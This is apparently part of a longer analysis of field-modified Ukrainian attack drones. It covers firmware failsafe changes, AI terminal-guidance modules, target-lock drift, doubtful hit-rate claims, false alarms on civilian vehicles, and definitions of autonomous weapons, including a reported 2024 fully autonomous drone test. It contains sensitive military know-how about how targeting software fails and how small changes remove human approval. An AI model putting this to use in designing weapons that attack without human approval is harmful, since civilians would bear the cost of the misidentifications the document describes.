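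A frontline workshop changes a drone's weight and balance whenever it fits a bigger battery or a different charge, and it knows far less about the aircraft than General Atomics did. General Atomics was also much better able to correct its mistake. It could trace the cause, and people with the authority to reject the fix examined it before the next flight. A workshop that needs its drones tonight can hardly wait six weeks for such an investigation and review, but its mistakes may go unnoticed for longer.

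### When new firmware meets an added module

Even an official update can change responses that the user didn't intend to change. According to the older version of PX4's guide, losing the data link to the ground station triggered a response only while the drone was flying a planned mission. PX4 removed this restriction in its next version.

The update also changed what happens when two faults occur together, such as when a drone loses its radio link, starts to return, and then runs low on battery. Under the older rules, the firmware ignored the user's chosen response to the low battery, and separate code determined what the drone did. Under the newer rules, the drone carries out the more severe of the chosen responses. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the current guide, still gives this rule. The newer rule is easier to predict and probably an improvement, but a unit that installed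 the update only for better handling would also have changed how its drones react to jamming.

Firmware differences matter most when a guidance module is steering the drone. In the older guide, a lost radio link triggers no response by default while an external computer controls the drone. In the newer guide, users can choose this exemption. A maker might, for example, test its module with firmware that ignores a lost link. If the pilot marks a target and jamming then cuts the link, the module keeps steering the drone. Different firmware may treat the same lost link as a fault, and the drone may stop and hover in front of the target.

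The opposite mistake is more dangerous to bystanders. A unit may rely on its drones to abandon an attack when the pilot loses contact. If new firmware ignores the lost link, the drone continues the attack and the pilot can no longer stop it.

New firmware can cause trouble by changing how the drone handles, even if every fault response stays the same. The module corrects the drone's course towards the target, and the firmware adjusts its tilt to follow the module's commands, so one feedback loop runs inside another. If the new firmware makes the drone respond more slowly or more sharply, the module's corrections may come too late or be too strong, like those in the table.

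Software engineers call such problems feature interactions. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes the usual pattern, in which developers design and test components separately and see unexpected behaviour only after combining them. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone carrying a donor organ between hospitals. One function plans the fastest route, and another makes the drone land if the battery runs low. When turbulence drains the battery, the two functions issue conflicting commands.

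Designers usually resolve conflicts between functions by ranking them in advance, so that the more important one takes priority. Chu and colleagues instead relax the requirements of both slightly, so that the drone flies more slowly and lands at a lower battery level than planned. Both solutions require a designer who knows about both functions. If a unit replaces the firmware under a module made by another company, there may be no such designer.

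A US Navy test showed that autonomy software can cause an accident when its rules don't suit the circumstances. On 23 June 2025 an uncrewed boat capsized the support boat towing it out of a Californian harbour, as a Navy spokesperson confirmed to DefenseScoop. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock accidentally released the lock that kept the boat's autonomy software switched off. The software had a rule to stay 80 metres from every other object, so the boat sped away from the towboat while still tied to it. The book adds that the towboat's captain went into the water and had no way to take control.

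A source told Reuters that this accident and a collision between two drone boats the following month came from human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. Neither involved a field modification, but the towing accident shows that a safety rule that makes sense on the open sea can be dangerous during towing.

The Navy's accident led to an investigation, a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of the boat's mode. A similar failure in an FPV drone would probably lead to none of this. The explosion usually destroys any record stored on board. Ordinary pilots also miss their targets on most flights, so one more miss would hardly stand out.

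### Unknown versions and unknown sources

To investigate a miss, a unit would first need to know which firmware the drone was running, and Ukraine's "act of change in technical condition" probably does not record this. Versions also change quickly. The 1001 firmware had reached version 53 by July 2025, two years after its first release. If the group numbered its releases consecutively, it issued a new one about every two weeks, so two drones of the same model altered a month apart could easily behave differently.

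The source of the firmware may be uncertain too. Russian Hackers for the Front does not publish the 1001 firmware. Service centres install it from laptops that the group supplies and updates from a remote server. The group apparently wants to keep the software away from civilians and Ukrainian forces, but there are occasional reports of leaked copies. A soldier who receives a leaked copy has no obvious way to tell whether someone has altered it.

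In July 2025, unidentified attackers broke into the group's servers, displayed a false message on the laptops and shut the servers down. The group told service centres to disconnect the laptops. At first it called the risk of malicious code in the firmware extremely low. It later checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and said it had found no changes. There is no evidence that the attackers tampered with any drone. But the crews had to rely on the developers' statements, because they could not compare their firmware with a published original.

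An attack in February 2024 hit another Russian volunteer project, which made firmware for drone controllers and monitors. Shakirov says its users temporarily could not update their controllers. Kyiv Post, apparently describing the same attack, repeats a much broader claim by Ukrainian military intelligence that Russian forces lost access to their drones. Even on Shakirov's narrower account, such an attack harms safety as well as supply, because developers cannot use the servers to send out a fix for a dangerous fault while the servers are down.

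## Terminal guidance added to piloted drones

With a guidance module, software takes over the steering from the pilot for the last part of the attack. This changes where the drone's commands come from, whereas new firmware changes how the drone carries them out. *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* (Velhan) reports that the TFL-1, a Ukrainian module, costs $50 to $100. One brigade has bought a hundred of them.

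### One attack from the pilot's side

Drone manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is one of the most widely used guidance systems in Ukraine. As on any other FPV flight, the pilot begins an attack by using the camera picture to steer towards the target area. An enlarged view in a corner of the screen makes targets easier to identify, and the screen also shows how badly jamming is disrupting the link. If the drone meets interference, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds its height, speed and direction until it has passed through.

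Once the pilot has found a target and confirmed it by eye, one command locks the software onto the chosen point. The drone then starts its final descent and needs no further input from the pilot. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust its course slightly, for instance to choose which part of a tank it strikes. CSIS calls this ability limited and describes no command for breaking off the attack.

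NPR watched a drone fitted with the TFL-1, a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, follow an old car. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot flipped a switch and a red square appeared around a moving truck. One program then tracked the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. Velhan lists three modes: green for manual tracking, red for AI targeting and blue for a neural-network mode meant for armoured vehicles.

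ZIR's software automatically detects possible targets in the picture before the pilot chooses one, and it can lock on from a kilometre away. According to CSIS, ZIR can operate autonomously at up to three kilometres.

The earlier the handover, the longer the drone can fly without a person controlling it. The table is based on assumed speeds of 25 metres per second for the drone and 1.4 metres per second for people walking near the target.

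| Distance flown by software | Time | How far a person walks meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m (TFL-1, lower figure) | 16 seconds | 22 m |
| 500 m (TFL-1, upper figure) | 20 seconds | 28 m |
| 1 km (ZIR's lock distance) | 40 seconds | 56 m |
| 3 km (ZIR's autonomous limit) | 2 minutes | 168 m |

Someone who was well clear of a vehicle when the pilot locked onto it can be standing beside it 20 seconds later.

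The radio link determines how much of that time the pilot loses. Suppose the pilot locks on at 500 metres and a portable jammer next to the target covers the last 300. The link works for the first eight seconds, and the drone flies without the pilot for the remaining twelve. If a hill blocks the signal as the drone descends, the pilot may lose nearly all of the 20 seconds. With no jamming and a clear line of sight, the pilot can watch until impact, but can intervene only if the module and the firmware allow it.

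Manual flight does not give complete control either. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, in which a drone at this speed covers 50 to 75 metres, so the pilot cannot react to anything that happens in the last few seconds. Losing three seconds of control is still much less serious than losing twelve.

When jamming cuts the link to an ordinary FPV drone, the attack usually fails, but a drone with a guidance module continues the attack if it has locked onto a target. The module therefore removes human control mainly from attacks that would otherwise not have reached their targets. Drones on optical cables avoid this trade-off because, unless the cable breaks, the pilot can see the target and turn away until the last moment.

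### A patch of the image or a recognised object

The simplest kind of target lock stores the part of the image the pilot marked and searches each new frame for the closest match. It works on a bunker as easily as on a vehicle. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares it to the focus tracking that good cameras have had for years.

The stored piece has to change during the approach because the target grows and turns in the picture, and each change can let in a little of the background. Suppose a truck stands in front of a heap of rubble, and the marked square includes some of both. If the truck moves into shadow, the rubble may be the better match in the next frame. The software stores that frame as its new reference, and after a few more steps it is following the rubble. Engineers call this drift. The pilot may not notice, because the square is still on the screen and appears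 to be tracking something.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The swerve is consistent with the lock drifting off the target, though the footage does not establish the cause. The Lancet's guidance is built in at the factory, so this kind of failure is not limited to modified drones. Hitting debris probably did little harm, but the drone would have steered towards a house in the same way if its lock had drifted onto one.

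A lock is more easily lost at long range. In a picture 640 pixels wide that covers a 90-degree view, a seven-metre truck seen from the side at 500 metres is four or five pixels long. Enlarging the picture on the screen makes those pixels bigger without adding detail. One Ukrainian manufacturer, cited by the Institute for the Study of War, said in May 2025 after nearly two years of testing that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, which is about where the TFL-1 is supposed to take over. The manufacturer also called the technology "raw" and said that the drones had trouble following moving targets. The modules may have improved in the year and a half since then, and the car in NPR's demonstration was moving, although it was alone on a dirt road.

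Alternatively, the software can recognise an object and follow it. A neural network trained on pictures of vehicles detects the truck anew in each frame, so it can find the truck again after shadow or trees obscure it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that this was among the biggest changes in his software.

Recognition is clearly better than image matching for following a truck under trees, but it is more prone to switching to another object of the same kind. If the truck disappears behind a barn and a different truck comes out, the software could follow the second truck because both fit the same category. The same could happen with people. Kate Bondar, a researcher on military AI, told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on footage from cheap cameras can distinguish a person from a tank but not a soldier from a civilian. If a soldier runs into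 a building and someone else walks out, such software has little basis for distinguishing the two.

Object recognition can also move the pilot's mark. In a Reuters report of November 2025, Pavlov and Hunder quote a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, whose guidance system has been trained on cars, motorcycles and other objects. Mex says that if he places his mark when the drone is two or three kilometres from a car, the system adjusts to the car. This is useful when the mark is slightly off, but a pilot who meant to mark a trench beside a parked car might lock onto the car instead. The pilot has still selected a target, but the drone may hit a different one. Software that selects targets without any mark goes further.

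An inflatable decoy tank has to fool only the pilot if the drone uses image matching, because that software will follow anything, but it may also fool recognition software. CSIS says AI can pick out decoys and camouflage that people miss, but also lists decoys among the things that confuse recognition software. Both can be true, since much depends on whether the training pictures included that sort of decoy. A strike on a decoy mostly wastes a drone, but the same weakness is more serious if it leads the software to follow a civilian lorry that resembles a military one.

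Both methods need a usable picture. In a test described by the Kyiv Independent, light rain blurred the camera of a D4, an attack drone that was navigating to a practice target by comparing images. It flew off course for about 20 minutes. Its operators deliberately did not intervene, and it eventually recovered and reached the target. An FPV drone in its last 20 seconds does not have time to recover this way.

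Software may be better than pilots at detecting vehicles in fog. According to Trench Art, an ordinary FPV pilot in fog has to get within about 50 feet of a vehicle to make out its shape, while the newer drones can pick out vehicles in poor visibility. This makes more attacks possible, but it weakens the safeguard of having a person confirm the target by eye, because a pilot who can hardly see the vehicle is mostly confirming what the software has found.

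A drone that has locked onto a target among trees may still fail to reach it. The Snake Island Institute's *Frontline Insights & Current Investment Gap in Defence Tech* (2025) quotes Michael, who commands a drone unit in the National Guard and doubts that a guided drone could avoid all the obstacles in its path. He says that summer foliage makes targets especially hard to find, and that Russian assaults now rely mainly on small groups of infantry rather than armoured vehicles. Velhan reports that an engineer in Ukraine's Nemesis brigade, which uses the TFL-1, told Le Monde that recognising soldiers on foot with confidence is extremely difficult without better optics. The targets that the software handles best are therefore becoming less common in assaults.

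### Modules sold apart from drones

Terminal guidance was originally a built-in feature, but the Ukrainian military now also buys it separately. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reports that the UB60D, a drone with a built-in TFL-1, has passed codification. The Fourth Law also offers the TFL-1 as a module for other FPV drones, according to UNITED24 Media. The defence ministry has certified the module too, and Velhan says about 20 brigades use it.

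The makers of the UB60D chose both the drone and the module and could test them together. A unit that buys modules separately and fits them itself is making a field modification, even though the ministry has certified the module.

CSIS describes the necessary hardware changes as relatively simple, such as replacing an analogue camera with a digital one. However, fitting and adjusting ZIR to a new type of drone still takes weeks, even though it comes with ready-made settings for standard four-propeller drones of common sizes. For fixed-wing drones, ZIR's maker supplies only the essential components and leaves the aircraft's balance and camera position to the drone's manufacturer. The module calculates its steering commands from where the target appears in the picture. If the camera points in a slightly different direction, or the drone turns more slowly than the module's maker expected, the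 same command produces a different flight path.

Several weeks is a long time for a workshop that spends about half an hour on each drone, but the adjustment is needed only once for each type. A unit therefore loses little if it uses a type for which the module's maker has already made the adjustment. Manuti's complaint about the number of models at the front matters here because the more types a brigade receives, the more likely it is that nobody has adjusted the module for one of them.

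A workshop can easily check that the red square appears around a car, but testing whether the drone will hit a car crossing its path at speed requires repeated flights, a moving target and expendable drones. CSIS says that the VGI-9 can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour and ZIR at up to 64. Those figures describe properly fitted modules, so they may not hold for a unit's own combination of drone and module.

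### What the hit rates measure

Most of the published success rates come from people who make, sell or use the guidance.

| Reported result | Who supplied it | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| From about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent | Soldiers and companies interviewed by CSIS | Engaging the target, within a "reasonable radius" |
| From 20 to 80 percent in one brigade, preliminary | The founder of The Fourth Law, to the Kyiv Independent | Hitting the drone's final target |
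| 10 hits in the first 10 launches | Test data on the TFL-1, in Velhan | Hitting the designated target |
| About half of the first 20 strikes | A Nemesis brigade pilot, in Velhan | A "successful" strike, not defined further |

The baseline in the CSIS estimates is imprecise. The study's summary gives 10 to 20 percent for drones without guidance, a wider range than in its main text, and highly skilled pilots do much better than either. The study also reports that guided attacks often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the percentages, but it isn't independent confirmation if the same people supplied both. The "reasonable radius" is also generous, since it means that a drone will probably hit a tank or a trench somewhere, but not necessarily where it does the most damage.

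An obvious weakness of Azhnyuk's figures is that he sells the module. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent she suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. The brigade's results may still be accurate, but this is a good reason to want the flight records.

The ten hits in ten launches included targets in places that radio signals could not reach, the situation the module was built for. The unit was impressed enough to order 30 more. But ten launches are very few, and the Nemesis brigade's success rate in combat was only one half. That is still several times what an ordinary pilot achieves by hand, though the module may have added little if the brigade's pilots were already highly skilled.

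The numbers also seem to measure different things, since some refer to missions or launches and others to strikes. Terminal guidance can help only drones that get close enough to lock on. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and loses 40 to faults, jamming or enemy fire before they reach that point. If the module then guides 80 percent of the remaining 60 to their targets, 48 drones succeed. The maker could truthfully advertise a hit rate of 80 percent, while the brigade could report 48 percent. For 75 percent of all missions to succeed, at least 75 percent of the drones would have to reach the lock-on point, even if the guidance never failed. The manufacturer who called the technology raw said that getting guided quadcopters within range of a target was itself a struggle. The highest figures are therefore probably success rates after lock-on, or come from missions flown in favourable conditions.

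The Snake Island Institute, which interviewed operators, commanders and engineers, concluded in April 2025 that the real-world results of terminal guidance were "still mixed". It cited an estimate by RUSI, a British defence think tank, that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. The estimate covers FPV drones in general, so it is better evidence of the problem guidance is meant to solve than of how well guidance works. The institute was writing for investors and had some reason to emphasise unsolved problems, but its finding that guidance was unreliable in complex terrain fits what pilots and engineers say elsewhere.

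More recent figures are just as hard to check. Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race*, from May 2026, says that guidance can make a novice pilot four times as effective, but it names no source and does not define "effective". A month later, in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, the president of the American company Shield AI put the hit rate of munitions that use its software at 75 percent or higher in real conflicts. This figure again comes from a seller, and it does not cover modules that units add to FPV drones. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* says, also without a source, that the TFL-1 makes missions two to five times as successful.

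In 2024, before anyone had reported an 80 percent hit rate, GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* relayed an unnamed official's prediction that the new guidance would raise hit rates to about that level. Later claims may cluster around 80 percent because the prediction was good, or because people tend to report the number they expected.

There is better evidence that use is growing. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) reports that autonomous attack drones are battering Russian supply lines. Units are unlikely to keep buying modules that never worked, so guidance very probably raises the hit rate, at least against vehicles, though it is still uncertain by how much.

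These figures do not measure how often drones hit the wrong object. If 80 drones in 100 hit their targets, the other 20 may all have fallen in empty fields, or some may have hit houses. A hit also does not show that the pilot chose the right target. Reuters described the target that Mex hit with the help of his guidance system as "what appeared to be" a Russian tank.

### Precision and bystanders

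A serious argument for guidance is that it protects civilians. If a unit needs eight or nine drones to hit one target, seven or eight explosive charges end up somewhere else, compared with at most one if it needs only one or two drones. A drone that loses its link near a village and crashes is also dangerous, and a tired pilot working with delayed video can easily hit the wrong thing. Anyone who objects to guidance because of the last 20 seconds of flight should also count the harm from drones that miss without it.

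But a smaller number of misses could still do more harm. A drone that loses its link crashes more or less at random, often in open country. A drone whose lock has slipped flies under control into another object, and objects that resemble a vehicle or stand close to one are more likely than an empty field to have people in or near them. Nobody has published the data needed to tell whether these misses do more harm overall.

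Guidance may also change the number of attacks and who carries them out. If each strike needs fewer drones, a unit can attack more targets with the same supply, including targets in fog or behind hills that it would previously have left alone. Total harm to bystanders could then rise even if each attack became safer. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate such systems in half an hour to a day. The software makes up for a new pilot's lack of flying skill, but the pilot still has to judge whether the vehicle on the screen is military.

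Settling the question would require a record of every armed drone launched, including those that missed or never locked on to a target. The record would need to show where each drone ended up and what or whom it hit, and ideally would be kept by people who don't sell the modules. Guided attacks would also have to be compared with manual attacks on similar targets in similar terrain and weather, because pilots may save the modules for the hardest missions or the easiest ones.

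Recordings from drones that fly on optical cables could fill one gap in the evidence by showing how often, and why, pilots break off an attack in the last 20 seconds. Pilots of these drones receive a clear picture until impact and can still turn away. If they almost never do, a target lock removes a choice that pilots rarely use. If they do so in one attack in fifty, a force that launches thousands of guided drones a month would carry out dozens of strikes that a pilot with a working link would have stopped.

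## Home-made target recognition and the definition of an autonomous weapon

Before locking a drone onto a truck, a pilot judges that the truck is worth attacking. Target recognition software can automate part of that judgement, and people outside the arms industry can now build such software.

### Who builds recognition software

Kryzhanivska (2025), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, describes a Ukrainian hobbyist who built two working models that recognise targets in FPV video. He had no team or budget and relied on free tools and self-study material. He also warned about the ethics of building and using such models, in peacetime as well as in war.

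A model that finds tanks in a video needs more work before it can be used as a weapon. It has to run on a small computer inside the drone, and the drone has to turn the model's output into steering. Brian Streem runs Vermeer, a company whose drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, he calls the neural network one piece among 35 other things that need to work.

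This obstacle is probably much smaller for a unit that already has guidance modules, because a module processes the camera image and steers the drone. The unit could change what the drone attacks by installing new recognition software, without building the rest of the system. The hobbyist's models would become part of a field modification if a unit put them on its drones.

Some people with the skills to do this already work for the armed forces. Euromaidan Press interviewed two who develop AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard. One, call sign Walrus, is a mathematician who has taught AI. The other, a programmer called Jack, says that hardware matters as much as software and that good sensors, especially thermal ones, are expensive.

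Companies also train models on footage from the war. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, says the company trained its model on "millions" of videos and on captured Russian data, and that the model identifies Russian targets with more than 80 percent certainty. In a demonstration, the software gave each vehicle in a picture a percentage, which reached 90 for some nearby vehicles and was lower for those in the background. Hipp expects the next version to match the best pilots.

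An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces was much less impressed with the models he had seen. He told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots found, even though the developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks. He was talking about Ukrainian models, so Hipp's may be better. But he was describing combat conditions and had nothing to sell, so his account is a better guide to what a unit should expect.

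A large amount of footage does not guarantee a good model. Ukrainian drones record terabytes of video a day, but the quality varies, and people have to find, sort and label the useful parts. This is among the most expensive steps in development, which limits what a hobbyist can do alone. The armed forces also keep much of the footage in their own databases, which gives the state some control over who can train models on it.

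### Classes, false alarms and missed targets

A recognition model sorts objects into classes that its developer chose in advance. ZIR's classes include minivans and trucks but not ambulances, so it would probably label an ambulance as a minivan. The label "tank" may not show which army the tank belongs to, since both armies use many of the same Soviet designs. The classes are based on appearance, but whether a soldier may attack something often depends on how it is being used. A civilian lorry carrying shells to the front can be a lawful target, while a military ambulance normally is not.

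The model can raise a false alarm, by labelling something as a target that isn't one, or a miss can occur, when it fails to detect a real target. Most models give each detection a score, and the developer sets the minimum score at which the software reports a target. A higher minimum gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

Even a model with low error rates can be wrong about half the vehicles it flags. Suppose that a drone's camera passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. The model detects 95 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It therefore flags 19 of the 20 military vehicles and about 20 of the 980 civilian ones. Of roughly 39 flagged vehicles, about half are civilian:

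civilian share of flags = (0.02 × 980) ÷ (0.02 × 980 + 0.95 × 20) = 19.6 ÷ 38.6 ≈ 51 percent

The model mistakes only a small percentage of civilian vehicles for military ones, but there are so many civilian vehicles that the false alarms add up. The share of military vehicles in the traffic, which statisticians call the base rate, can matter more than the quality of the model.

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Military vehicles detected | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Civilian share of all flags |
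|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 2% | 51% |
| 20 | 100% | 2% | 49% |
| 20 | 95% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 500 | 95% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 95% | 2% | 91% |

Perfect detection hardly helps the civilians in this example, because it doesn't reduce false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% helps a great deal. So does flying where half of the vehicles are military, which may be realistic close to the front, where few civilians remain. But software that works well there could be wrong about most of the vehicles it flags on a road further back with ordinary traffic, even if nobody has changed its code. Trench Art's report of autonomous drones attacking Russian supply lines is worrying for this reason.

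Hipp's 80 percent needs the same caution. The percentage beside a vehicle is the software's own score, which may not be accurate elsewhere even if it was accurate on the training footage. If half the vehicles in that footage were military, 98 percent of those the example model flagged would have been military. On the road with 20 military vehicles in 1,000, the figure would be 49 percent.

A low false-alarm rate is also hard for a small team to demonstrate. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.2 percent requires testing the system on about 1,500 civilian vehicles with no false alarms. The vehicles would need to differ from one another and be shown as they would appear on a drone's camera. Someone who has mostly collected footage of Russian tanks may not have footage of that many civilian vehicles.

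The error rates also change with the season and the enemy's behaviour. A model trained on summer footage can make more errors in snow. After Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Russian crews painted their aircraft differently and laid tyres on them. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that this could make the aircraft look different from the images in a drone's software.

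A pilot who checks each flag can reject many of the false alarms. If the pilot accepts all 19 correct flags and rejects nine out of ten wrong ones, the drones attack 19 military vehicles and about two civilian ones. Removing this check raises the number of civilian vehicles attacked to about 20. The real benefit of the check depends on how well the pilot can see and how much time there is.

### Four modified drones under the American definition

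The confirmation step also affects whether a weapon counts as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote in March that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The US definition, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not bind Ukraine, but it is detailed enough to apply to particular drones.

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To select means to identify an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" targets or groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a type of tank is not, so an operator who tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model has not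 selected a target.

| What the modified drone does | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot selects a truck and software follows it | Semi-autonomous | Software only steers towards the pilot's target |
| Software suggests vehicles and the pilot confirms one | Semi-autonomous | Software may find and rank candidates if the pilot makes the choice |
| Software loses the truck and attacks another | Depends on the software's design | The switch may be an error or an intended function |
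| Software searches an area and attacks what it finds | Autonomous | The operator has usually chosen a place and a class, but no target |

A small software change can turn a drone into an autonomous weapon. Suppose a drone attacks a suggested vehicle only if the pilot agrees, and a programmer changes the rule so that it attacks unless the pilot objects. The screen may look almost the same, but the drone is now autonomous, because the directive includes weapons that do not need an operator's approval, even if the operator can override them. If jamming cuts the link, the pilot can no longer object.

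The drone that switches trucks is harder to classify. The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what someone intends them to do, so this drone might fit both definitions, because its pilot meant to hit one truck but its software can attack another. The most sensible reading is that the classification depends on what the software is meant to follow. If it is meant to follow only the original truck and mistakes another for it, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon that has failed. If it is meant to accept any truck once the first has disappeared, it is selecting targets, and the drone is autonomous.

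A programmer could turn one kind of drone into the other by changing what the software accepts as a match. A unit might well want this change, since a drone that has lost its target is otherwise wasted. Video of the attack would look the same for both kinds, with the drone turning from one truck to another. Ukraine's paperwork for altered drones probably would not record the difference either.

A drone that searches for its target is not always autonomous under the directive. An operator might see a column of five tanks and send a drone to find and hit one of them. The column is a specific group, so the operator has made the selection. For the same reason, the directive does not count some "fire and forget" weapons as autonomous, if crews use tactics that make the seeker likely to detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. If the operator sends the same drone, with the same software,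 to look for any tanks in the area, it is an autonomous weapon.

In the United States, autonomous weapons normally need senior Pentagon approval, and this also applies when a change makes an existing weapon autonomous. Whether a modified weapon counts as autonomous therefore affects whether it needs that approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes writers for applying several of the terms used to classify these weapons to any weapon that operates without constant human control. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year, so details of the 2023 wording may already be out of date.

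### A definition with optional parts

In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft from November, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that the American definition is too broad. It covers landmines and missile interceptors as well as drones and, taken literally, even combat dogs and human soldiers. They say it also excludes a temporarily broken weapon, because such a weapon cannot select anything.

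One proposed minimal definition covers machine-based weapons which, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Users of the definition then add the details they need, such as which functions are autonomous, how autonomous each one is, and whether the weapon targets people or objects.

The minimal definition sorts the four drones much as the directive does, but it is clearer about the drone that switches trucks. Software that mistakes one truck for another is not functioning properly, so the mistake alone does not make the drone autonomous. With a field modification, however, people may disagree about what counts as proper functioning. If a drone was built to follow one truck and a unit rewrote its software to attack any truck it saw, the manufacturer would call the drone faulty but the unit would say it worked.

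Lundgren and Wood mostly set aside things that people use as autonomous weapons but did not design as such. They give the example of an insurgent who removes the crash-avoidance system from a self-driving car and rams a military gate. They would call this a car "being used as" an autonomous weapon, partly to keep weapons law from applying to civilian cars. The distinction works for the car, but less well for a drone whose software a unit has rewritten to search for and attack vehicles. The unit, rather than the factory, designed that behaviour, so it seems better to treat whoever modifies a weapon as the designer of what they changed.

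A much narrower definition can be worse. Until 2022, Britain's defence ministry counted a system as autonomous only if it understood "higher-level intent and direction". None of the four drones would clearly meet that standard, including the one that searches an area and attacks without human approval. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the definition had a political purpose, because it let the ministry say it had no autonomous weapons.

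According to Lundgren and Wood, a United Nations expert group has agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, although not every state has accepted it. It resembles the American definition but adds the condition that the attack results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think the definition is still too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would help where the functions are spread over several machines. For example, software on a reconnaissance drone might pick a vehicle and automatically send its position to an attack drone, which flies there and hits it. Someone who examined only the attack drone could conclude that it just follows instructions, even though no person chose the target.

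For a modified drone, the most useful part of Lundgren and Wood's proposal is the list of functions. A commander learns very little from the label "AI drone", but a description such as "software suggests vehicles, the pilot confirms one, and the drone continues if the link fails" shows who chooses the target and when the pilot loses control. A unit could write that description without settling how to define an autonomous weapon.

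### The test in 2024

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) cites a New Scientist report of 10 June 2026 that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones two years earlier. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and told journalists about the test at a Ukrainian embassy event in London.

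By this account, ten quadcopters took part in the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. dev.ua reports that programmers set them to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. The drones sent back no video and had no link to an operator. In Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy says, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." According to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he said his company had not repeated the trial.

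Nobody has independently verified the story. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, August 2026) reported that the Ukrainian government had not confirmed it and probably would not. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The article adds that Ukraine prohibits AI during the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, that ban would also rule out the guidance modules that Ukraine's defence ministry has certified, so either the actual rule must be narrower or units must not be following it.

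In *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, gives two reasons to doubt the story. It would be odd to test a weapon without collecting data on how it performed, and the team could have tested navigation and targeting without explosives. The first objection is stronger, because without video the team could learn what the drones had hit only by inspecting the area later, and could hardly learn what the drones had overlooked. But armies at war sometimes try things out on the enemy first, so neither objection shows that the story is false. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he has a reason to make them sound impressive, although a boast about killing everything in an area could also cause his company legal trouble.

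If the story is true, the drones may have needed very little recognition ability. Kokhanovskyy said they would kill everything they saw, so they may not have had to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Sari points out that the operators could have made that distinction beforehand if they knew the area contained no civilians, and that the drones would then have been less autonomous than the reports suggest. They would still be autonomous weapons under the American definition, because the software selected which people to attack within the area the operators chose. Checking for civilians before launch would also not spare any wounded or surrendering soldiers in the area, whom the law protects.

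Whether this was the first autonomous killing depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon. Landmines meet the broad definition that Lundgren and Wood criticise, and they have killed people without a human decision for well over a century. The claim that this was the first makes sense only for weapons that move and search for targets, and even then it depends on one man's account.

### Russia's V2U

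The evidence for Russia's V2U, a small fixed-wing attack drone, includes examples recovered by Ukrainian forces. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of the drone, which Russian forces had been using in the Sumy region. The agency concluded that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The drone carried a camera and a computer that could run recognition software, and it probably navigated by comparing the camera picture with stored images of the terrain. Russia builds the V2U as a complete product, so its autonomy is not a field modification.

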